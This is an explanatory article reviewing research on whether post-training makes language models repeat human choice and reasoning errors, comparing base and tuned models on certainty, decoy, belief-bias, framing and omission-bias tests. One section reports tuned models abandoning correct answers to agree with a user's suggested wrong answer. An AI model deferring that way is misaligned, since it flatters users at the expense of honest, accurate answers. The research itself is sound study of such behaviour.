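# Does post-training make language models more humanlike in their errors?

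## What does it mean for a model to make humanlike errors?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After this stage it is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, much of which draws on human judgments of what a good answer looks like. People make systematic mistakes when they choose, estimate and reason, and psychologists have spent decades cataloguing them. Researchers now run the psychologists' experiments on language models to find out whether post-training adds such mistakes or removes them.

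People offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000 tend to choose the $4,000. When both probabilities are multiplied by four, so that the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, most people switch to the $3,000. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral 7B, a small open base model, and its tuned version, Mistral-Instruct, on hundreds of questions of this type. Making the $3,000 option certain raised its share of choices by 3 percentage points in the base model and by 29 in the tuned model.

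Choosing the sure $3,000 is reasonable on its own, since a cautious person may well value it more than the gamble. The mistake is combining that choice with the 20% gamble in the other question. If u(x) is the value a person places on x dollars, with u(0) = 0, then choosing the sure money means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Choosing the 20% gamble means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). This contradicts the first inequality, so no set of values is consistent with both choices.

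### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training on text prediction alone gives a model a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. During the text-prediction stage, human judgment enters only through the training text, which contains both people's sound reasoning and their mistakes.

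Instruction tuning keeps the same prediction objective but changes the training text. The model trains on instructions paired with good responses, with special markers separating the two, and only the response counts towards the training signal. Somebody has to decide what a good response is. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. Newer recipes rely more on other models to produce the examples, so the human contribution is often indirect. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them machine-written.

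The next step uses comparisons. A rater sees two or more answers to one prompt and marks which is better, and developers fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score, to predict those verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

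The chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if a scores 1 point higher, and 88% if a scores 2 points higher. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, with no separate term for truth. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a well-fitted reward model will score the wrong one higher.

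Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The instruction-tuned model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this and no human labels at all, which means that the raters' influence at this point runs entirely through the fitted scores. Because those scores are reliable only near the kind of answers that raters saw, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the distribution of answers that maximises reward minus penalty:

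π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The new probability of answer y is the reference model's probability multiplied by e raised to the power of the reward divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. A large β keeps the multiplier close to 1, so the probabilities change little, and as β shrinks the reward increasingly determines them.

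Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The Bradley-Terry score gap is then about 0.41. At β = 1, the optimum gives answer a 60% of the probability that the two answers share, which is exactly the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it gives answer a about 98%. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but a mild preference among raters can still become a near-fixed habit in the model, whether that preference is for better answers or for a shared mistake. The penalty also does little to counter habits from earlier training. The reference model is normally the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty pulls the model towards whatever instruction tuning added.

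Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which equals β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Developers can therefore use the language model's own probabilities in place of reward scores and train it directly on the comparisons.

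The comparisons no longer have to come from people. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO now contain the judgments of a strong AI model. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny Qwen model wrote the rejected one. Before attributing an error in a recent model to "human feedback", researchers therefore need to check whether the feedback came from humans.

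The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program replaces the reward model and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it is rewarded when its final answer is 77, regardless of how agreeable its explanation is. For code, the program runs tests. People still choose the problems and write the answer keys, but their preferences among answers don't affect the reward. Many developers also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model at this stage, because a correct-answer check is harder to fool than a reward model. The gamble about $4,000 has no answer key, so this kind of training affects the model's response to it only indirectly.

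Developers combine these stages in different ways. For example, DeepSeek trained R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at length on problems with checkable answers, then instruction-tuned it on a broad range of tasks, and finally trained it with both checkable rewards and preference scores.

### Wrong like people, or just wrong

An answer can only be an error relative to a standard. The normative answer is the one that a stated standard requires, whether that standard is logic, probability theory or consistent preference. For example, this argument is logically invalid: all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, and therefore some diamonds are transparent. The transparent gems might all be sapphires. People often accept the argument anyway because they know the conclusion is true. This is a human error pattern, a systematic departure from the normative answer that experiments have found in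 people.

Models also make mistakes that people do not. In one of the experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Flan-T5, a tuned model from Google, sometimes switched its choice to a decoy, a product designed to be plainly worse than another one on the list. People shown a decoy instead become more likely to choose the product that it makes look good.

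Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, classify each response as rational, human-like (irrational in the way that most human participants were), or neither. Measuring only accuracy would combine the last two categories and hide whether a model's errors are humanlike.

Suppose that a base model answers 100 questions and gives 40 normative answers, 20 that repeat the human error and 40 that match neither. After tuning, it might give 55 normative answers and repeat the human error in the other 45. It would then be more accurate, but its remaining errors would be far more humanlike. Tuning could instead leave it with 20 normative answers, 20 human errors and 60 that match neither, which is much less accurate and no closer to people. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model's errors have become more humanlike. Itzhak and colleagues found something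 like the first case across three generations of GPT-3 models, where accuracy on logical arguments rose together with the human bias towards believable conclusions.

People also disagree with one another. If 65% of participants take the sure money, a model that takes it every time reproduces the majority's error but never gives the answer the other 35% chose. Such a model is "humanlike" if the word means making a typical human mistake, but not if it means matching the distribution of human answers. Studies use both senses, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

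### How researchers measure it

Researchers can detect a particular bias by comparing a model's answers to treatment and control questions. The two versions are identical except that the treatment question includes an element that sways people, such as certainty or a decoy. The researcher marks the option towards which people shift as the target. The bias score is the share of target choices in treatment questions minus the share in control questions, so a model that picks the target 90% of the time in treatment and 70% in control scores 0.20. Positive scores mean a shift in the human direction, and negative scores mean a shift the other way. This method works even when no single answer is correct, so it suits the gamble. It can miss a bias when a model already picks the target nearly every time in the control questions. Flan-T5, for example, chose the more expensive product so often without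 a decoy that adding one meant to favour that product had almost no room to raise the score.

Another design uses records of real participants. The researcher gives the model the instructions and choices a participant saw, then records the probability it assigns to what the participant did next. The average logarithm of that probability over many responses measures how well the model predicts people, whether or not their answers are correct. A model can show a textbook human bias and still score much worse than a coin toss if it is too certain. Suppose 65% of participants take a sure payment over a gamble. A model that gives that choice a probability of 65% scores −0.65 on average, a coin toss scores −0.69, and a model that gives it 99% scores −1.62.

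Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Confidence may mean the probability that the model assigns to its answer or the certainty that its wording conveys, and the two can differ. These tests compare a model with perfect calibration, not with people. Although people are often overconfident, calling a model's overconfidence humanlike requires evidence that people are overconfident on the same kind of question and to a similar degree.

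### Why compare a model with its own base

Comparisons between different assistants cannot settle what post-training does. Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer and larger ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave one such answer out of six, and Claude 3 Opus gave four. On questions about beliefs, where probability theory supplies a right answer, newer and larger models were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF is partly responsible for the shift towards human-like preferences. That may be true, but Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus are entirely different models, so the difference in their answers could come from any stage of training.

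A base model and its post-trained version share the same architecture, size and pretraining data. If they answer differently, the cause is either post-training or the way the researcher obtained the answers.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) give a reason to take that second possibility seriously. They argue in *Position* that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one. A textbook might print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in this style is doing what it was trained to do. They gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," and matching prompts from which a conclusion does follow. Most of the models completed both types with the same verbal pattern, which was valid in one case and a fallacy in the other. On this view, the fallacy reflects word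 patterns rather than a reasoning bias.

A base model that picks options at random gets a bias score of zero, the same as a perfectly consistent chooser. Tuning may then seem to create a bias when it has only taught the model to engage with the question. Base Mistral provides some evidence for this concern. When Itzhak and colleagues placed a few unrelated example choices before the gamble, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low.

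Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on tuned models. This is sensible for measuring how well models reason, but finding out what tuning changed requires testing the base model too. A low bias score from the base model should count only if its answers also show some sensitivity to the prizes and probabilities in the question. Example questions can help, though a model may also copy superficial patterns from them.

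Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published checkpoints from every training stage, so researchers can test the same model after instruction tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning to see where a bias appears. They also released versions trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without preference training. If one of those versions acquired the certainty bias, preference training could not be the cause.

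Before calling the base model finished, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. So a small gap between a recent base model and its tuned version may only mean that some of the tuning had already happened.

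## Do post-trained models show choice and reasoning biases that base models lack?

The claim that tuning gives language models human biases goes back to Itzhak and colleagues, who compared three model families before and after tuning. Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since replaced them. Newer papers still cite the study for this claim, including *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which examines how biases change as models reason for longer.

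### Three experiments on people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the decoy effect in 1982. Their participants chose between two products, each better than the other in one respect. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The experimenter then adds a decoy, which is worse in every respect than one of the products but better than the other in some respect. A $440 phone with a rating of 50 would be a decoy for the $350 phone, because it costs more and has a lower rating, but its rating is still higher than the $130 phone's. Almost nobody should want the decoy, yet adding one makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone. No fixed ranking can produce that switch, because a third phone gives someone who prefers the $130 phone to the $350 phone no reason to reverse that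 order.

The certainty effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, is the switch from the $4,000 option to the $3,000 one when the chance of winning each prize rises fourfold and the $3,000 becomes certain. Itzhak and colleagues describe the rational choice as the one with the higher expected value, which is the $4,000 option both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000). This definition is stricter than necessary, because expected utility theory, which weights a person's own value for each prize by its probability, rules out only the switch. The stricter definition doesn't affect the results, since the bias score counts only the switch.

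In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Half of the conclusions were believable, such as "cigarettes are addictive", and half were not. Participants showed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They less often rejected valid arguments because the conclusion was hard to believe.

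Itzhak and colleagues wrote templates for each experiment and generated thousands of questions from them. The decoy set has 432 questions with two products and 5,184 with a decoy added, covering frying pans, phones, cars and real estate at prices from about $10 to $500,000. The certainty set has 336 questions in which both options are gambles and 504 in which one is certain, with prizes between $2,400 and $5,000. For belief bias, the researchers used 672 arguments about real things and 672 about invented ones ("All zint are thade"). Invented terms have no real-world associations, so a difference between the two sets shows how far knowledge of the world interferes with a model's judgments of logic.

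### What changed after tuning

The GPT-3 family includes two of OpenAI's tuned models: davinci-002, which had instruction tuning, and davinci-003, which also had RLHF. Flan-T5 is Google's T5 after instruction tuning on a large collection of language tasks. In the table, a positive bias score means a shift in the human direction. The table has two decoy scores because the decoy can favour either the more expensive or the cheaper product.

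| Model | Decoy favours dearer product | Decoy favours cheaper product | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
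| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On the certainty and belief questions, every tuned model scored at least 0.17 and no base model scored above 0.09. The rise from T5 to Flan-T5 on the certainty questions was not statistically significant, but most of the others were.

The decoy results are much weaker evidence. Only three of the eight scores from tuned models are above zero, and no tuned model showed the effect in both directions. A negative score can also occur without any preference, because a model that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. GPT-3, which nearly always picked the last option, scored −0.15 and −0.17. Davinci-003, which scored −0.02 and 0.08, had mostly stopped choosing by position and had acquired at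 most a faint decoy effect.

Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5 had instruction tuning only, so reinforcement learning on raters' comparisons did not produce their scores. Itzhak and colleagues argue that RLHF can add to the effect, because the certainty score rose from 0.24 in davinci-002 to 0.67 in davinci-003. OpenAI did not publish how it trained either model, so other changes could explain the rise. But the developers of Olmo 3 released the model from every training stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to Olmo 3's choices after each tuning stage. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning on checkable answers changed the fitted values systematically. That analysis has no base model and measures attitudes to risk in general, so it bears on the RLHF claim but not on instruction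 tuning.

In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the arguments rose together with belief bias. Both can rise if a model starts out guessing, because it is then right half the time on every kind of argument and shows no bias. Suppose tuning raises its accuracy to 95% where belief and logic agree and 65% where they conflict. With equal numbers of each, it is now right 80% of the time, with a 30-point gap between the two kinds. But accuracy and bias don't have to rise together. GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI never released, judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any of the older GPT models, and had less belief bias than davinci-002 or davinci-003.

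The bias score can also be misleading. The larger of two Flan-T5 models accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than the smaller one, but had a lower bias score. This is because it also accepted many more invalid arguments about invented things, which reduced the difference between the two sets.

### Could the base models do the task?

The researchers tested tuned and base models differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but base models tended to continue with more questions instead of answering, so for those they compared the likelihoods of the possible answers. They divided each likelihood by the likelihood of the same answer after the bare word "Answer:", to remove any general bias toward, say, "Option 2". This correction can reverse a choice. If "Option 2" has a probability of 60% after the bare word and 55% after the full question, and "Option 1" has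 40% and 45%, the method records "Option 1". A small check on tuned models gave similar results with and without the correction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the tuned models also had a different prompt. Mistral-Instruct, for example, was told to reply with only its choice.

The scores depended a good deal on the prompt as well as the model. After seeing a few unrelated example choices, base Mistral matched the certainty score of 0.31 that Mistral-Instruct got without examples. But examples raised Mistral-Instruct's score too, so some gap may remain when both models see them. For davinci-003, a single example lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.43.

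Chan and colleagues note that a model may copy the proportions of the answers in its examples. That can't explain base Mistral's score of 0.31, because the researchers used every order of the options, so a lean towards "Option B" would cancel out. Base Mistral must have responded to something in the options, although that could be as shallow as the option with a certain outcome taking fewer words to state. The other base models' scores stayed low, which may mean that they had no bias or that they weren't doing the task.

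A further difficulty affects models that do attend to the prizes. Economists have met it in people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the switch, but also explains that random slips can produce it in someone whose underlying values obey expected utility theory. Slips are more common when two options are close in value, and cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. A common formula for noisy choice makes this exact:

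P(takes the $3,000) = σ(d) when it is certain, and σ(d / 4) when its probability is 25%

Here d = s × (u(3,000) − 0.8 × u(4,000)), and s measures how reliably the chooser acts on its values. If a chooser slightly prefers the sure money, its bias score can rise with s even though its values stay the same. If it is very unreliable, with d = 0.2, it takes the $3,000 in 55% of cases when the money is certain and 51% when it is not, so its bias score is 0.04. If it is more reliable, with d = 2.8, the shares are 94% and 67%, and the score is 0.27. These scores are close to base Mistral's 0.03 and Mistral-Instruct's 0.29.

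So tuning could raise the certainty score by making answers less erratic. A tuned model that always gives its most likely answer makes no random slips, but its choices can still vary with phrasing, prize amounts and option order, which over hundreds of questions has the same effect as random slips. Under this formula, the score can't exceed about 0.27. Under any noise that pushes equally in both directions, it can't exceed 0.50, because the chooser takes its preferred option at least half the time in both versions. Such noise can't explain davinci-003's score of 0.67, so that model's choices really were inconsistent. The other three tuned models' scores of 0.17 to 0.29 are much less conclusive.

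There is direct evidence that tuning reduces this kind of noise. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave lottery choices to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then fitted the same noisy-choice formula to the models' choices using many different utility functions. The best function predicted 70% of base Llama's choices and 94% of the tuned version's. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. High predictability doesn't necessarily mean consistent values, since a model that nearly always took the safer lottery would also be easy to predict. Not every kind of post-training has this effect, as the best function predicted only 60% of the choices of a Llama 8B model trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1.

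Belief bias allows a better test because the arguments have right answers, so a researcher can see whether a base model distinguishes valid from invalid ones. Lampinen and colleagues tested three models without instruction tuning (two sizes of PaLM 2 and the older Chinchilla) and two with it. All five judged arguments more accurately when the conclusion's believability agreed with the logic. The larger PaLM 2 was good at recognising valid arguments, so it was clearly doing the task, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 2, performed much like it. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied on believability and largely ignored the logic. Across all the reasoning tasks in the study, instruction tuning made no consistent difference to accuracy or to the size of the bias. The bias remained when the researchers tried other prompts, worked examples and scoring without the likelihood correction.

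This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning creates belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues knew of the problem, since they based their test arguments on work by Dasgupta and colleagues that had found the bias in a base model. Their base models probably judged the arguments too poorly, at least with that prompt, for the bias to show. Some of the same researchers later argued in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) that pretraining is the main source of such biases.

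### Tests on newer models

Belief bias is still easy to find in recent tuned models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten of them on syllogisms. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, its accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when the truth of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. The paper also found that the model's internal representations of "valid" and "true" point in similar directions, and that shifting its activity along the "true" direction made it call more arguments valid.

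However, the size of the bias varies widely among post-trained models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models and found an average gap of 11 points between arguments where logic and intuition agree and arguments where they conflict. The gap was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but about one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A "thinking" version of Qwen3 with 80 billion parameters still had a gap of 28 points, so training for long reasoning does not guarantee a small one. Neither study includes base models, so they can't show how much of the bias in these models was added by post-training.

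*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models with their base versions on choices under risk. It uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4 and so on), so the expected winnings are infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play. Huang and colleagues asked the models for bids in the original game and in variants that capped the number of tosses, allowed 100 plays, or changed the player's wealth or job.

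Across three pairs of Qwen3 models, tuning lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons, which looks more human, and raised it in 5. The way bids responded to the variants changed much less. Of 42 response patterns, 10 moved towards the human one and 30 stayed the same. The number of patterns that tracked a mathematical limit, such as the exact expected value, fell from 17 to 8 after tuning, but the number that counted as humanlike rose only from 2 to 5. Most of the tuned models' patterns were neither. The standard for "humanlike" came from earlier research on people, not from participants who saw the same prompts. One of the three supposed base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lacks the "Base" label that the other two carry, so that pair may compare two tuned models.

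Moral choices give stronger support to the original claim. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with human participants on dilemmas in which one option is to do nothing. Both showed omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action, but it was stronger in the models. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could change when the question asked about refraining instead of acting. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compares models with and without fine-tuning and attributes both tendencies to the fine-tuning, which would mean that it exaggerated a human bias and added one that people don't share.

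The largest differences between base and tuned models come from a test with misleading cues. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, asked five pairs of models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue might be a remark from the user ("I've grown to believe that C is the answer"), an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples or a made-up earlier reply from the model. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. Base Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the tuned version 5,953 times. For Mistral 7B the counts were 95 and 5,626.

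Raw counts exaggerate the gap, because a question only counts if the model gets it right without the cue, and base models did so far less often. Among the questions on which a model either kept its right answer or switched to the suggested one, base Llama switched on 0.3% and tuned Llama on 47%. For Mistral the figures are 7% and 50%. These gaps are still very large, but they may partly reflect the base models' difficulty in expressing an answer. When the cue was a misleading argument, base OLMo-2 produced no usable pairs, and the other base models apart from Qwen produced very few, because they rarely gave a readable answer letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked for traces of the cues in the base models' internal activity, and found a clear one only for the user's explicit suggestion. If the models had taken in the cues but couldn't express their answers, more cues should have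 left clear traces.

It is unclear whether these errors are humanlike. People also defer to suggestions, but the experiment had no human participants, and a fabricated earlier reply has no obvious human counterpart.

In OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the rate of switching rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, before any preference training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found smaller changes with a different measure. In Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, susceptibility to cues rose by 0.054 from the base model to the instruction-tuned version. In three sizes of OLMo, the final reinforcement learning stage added 0.015 to 0.074 on the main set of cues, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without a cue both before and after that stage.

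Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, with its base model switching on 54% of questions and its tuned version on 24%. Its developer, Alibaba, had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up tuned models' tendencies before its own tuning. Gupta and colleagues could not test that explanation.

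## Do post-trained models react more to how a question is worded?

Rewording a question, unlike adding a user's suggestion or an irrelevant fact, leaves its content unchanged, so a consistent respondent should answer both versions the same way. People often don't. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and a 2-in-3 chance of saving nobody. 72% of participants chose the sure programme, but only 22% chose it in a version that said 400 people would die under it. The outcomes are identical, so no view about the value of lives can justify the difference. When people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently, it is called the framing effect.

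Other changes in wording, such as a few typos in a survey question, make no significant difference to people's answers. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that switches its answer when "saved" becomes "die" may have a human bias, or it may switch its answer after any change to the prompt.

### Survey questions and typos

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested both. They took questions from Pew Research surveys on subjects such as politics, technology and family, and altered them to make 2,578 pairs. In 739 pairs, the alteration was one of five that sway people:

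| Change to the question | What people tend to do |
|---|---|
| "More united or more divided?" becomes "Wouldn't you agree that it is more united?" | Agree with the statement (acquiescence) |
| "Not allowed" becomes "forbidden" | Answer differently, although the meaning is the same |
| The options appear in reverse order | Favour those near the top of the list |
| A "don't know" option joins the middle option | Spread over both if they have no opinion |
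| The middle option disappears | Move to the mild options on either side |

The other 1,839 pairs changed only the spelling. Some questions had random wrong letters, some had letters swapped within words, and some had the middle of each word scrambled ("Do you thnik that pvarite citziens"). Earlier research had found that people's answers are robust to these misspellings.

Nine models answered each question 50 times. They included three sizes of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, each in a base version and a chat version with instruction tuning and RLHF. The chat models reacted less than the base models to most of the wording changes that sway people, especially leading statements and the switch to "forbidden". The exception was leaving out the middle option, which changed the chat models' answers more.

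With typos, the difference went the other way. Both versions of a model shifted significantly in 29 comparisons, and the chat version shifted more in 23 of them. Its shifts were 81% larger on average. Each shift is an average over many questions, so random changes in individual answers would largely cancel out. The typos must therefore have pushed the models consistently towards or away from particular options.

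The base models weren't especially humanlike either. The largest one came closest to the human pattern, but typos still changed its answers significantly on the questions for three of the five biases. Tjuatja and colleagues also compared the models with human trends from earlier research, rather than with people answering the same questions.

As with the certainty effect, some of the difference between base and chat models could come from how decisively they answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a similar formula for reactions to wording:

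P(chooses an option) = σ((θ + m) / s) with one wording, and σ((θ − m) / s) with the other

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option, m is the pull of the wording, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its preference changes. Suppose m is 0.1. A model with no preference (θ = 0) shifts by 10 percentage points between wordings if s is 0.5, but by 76 points if s is 0.05. A model with a clear preference (θ = 0.5) shifts by 8 points if s is 0.5, but by almost nothing if s is 0.05. A lower s, which makes answers more decisive, can therefore increase or reduce a model's reaction to wording even if m stays the same.

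But decisiveness alone probably doesn't explain the Llama 2 results. The researchers added typos to the same questions they had reworded, so more decisive answers should have changed the reactions to typos and to rewording in roughly the same way. Instead, one mostly fell and the other rose. RLHF is a more likely cause than instruction tuning, because Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with only instruction tuning, showed no clear change from its base model. But Solar and the chat models were trained on different data, which could hide an effect they have in common.

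Even the labels on the options can change a chat model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model seemed to have moral preferences, such as sparing the larger group. With the same options labelled "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of those preferences reversed. Oh and Demberg didn't test the base version, so their experiment can't show whether post-training caused this sensitivity.

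### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The strongest evidence that post-training amplifies a human bias concerns omission bias in moral choices. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the participants. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

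The models' stronger omission bias appeared in those 13. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This makes the result hard to explain as strict rule-following.

A model can also seem to favour inaction just because it tends to answer "no". Suppose you are in an important meeting and your roommate needs help. The model could be asked "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" If it answers "no" to both, it has recommended opposite actions. A model that prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, recommending that you stay in the meeting both times. Its bias shows only when the situation changes. If the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, doing nothing means staying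 to help, so the model now recommends helping.

The second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas to separate these tendencies and found both. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found the lean towards "no" in every model except GPT-4o.

The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the effect sizes. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of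 the time when it meant doing nothing.

In the first study, people had a weaker omission bias than the models, but on the everyday dilemmas they showed little or none, so the models' bias isn't always an exaggerated version of a human one. The models' lean towards "no" is even harder to call human, because survey respondents tend to agree with statements, which pushes them towards "yes".

Only the fourth study looked at training. Cheung and colleagues compared the tuned Llama 3.1 with its base model and with Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The tuned model had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the other two did not. The base model's result is convincing only if its answers depended on the dilemmas and weren't random. Centaur is also fine-tuned, so its result suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to produce these biases and that the content of the training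 matters.

Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had "induced the biases". Results from one model family can't establish that, but it could plausibly happen because a rater usually judges answers to one prompt at a time. One rater may find "No, stay in the meeting" sensible and another may find "no, don't stay" sensible, without either seeing that the model has contradicted itself. Maier likewise argues that raters' judgments of individual responses aren't enough to detect such biases.

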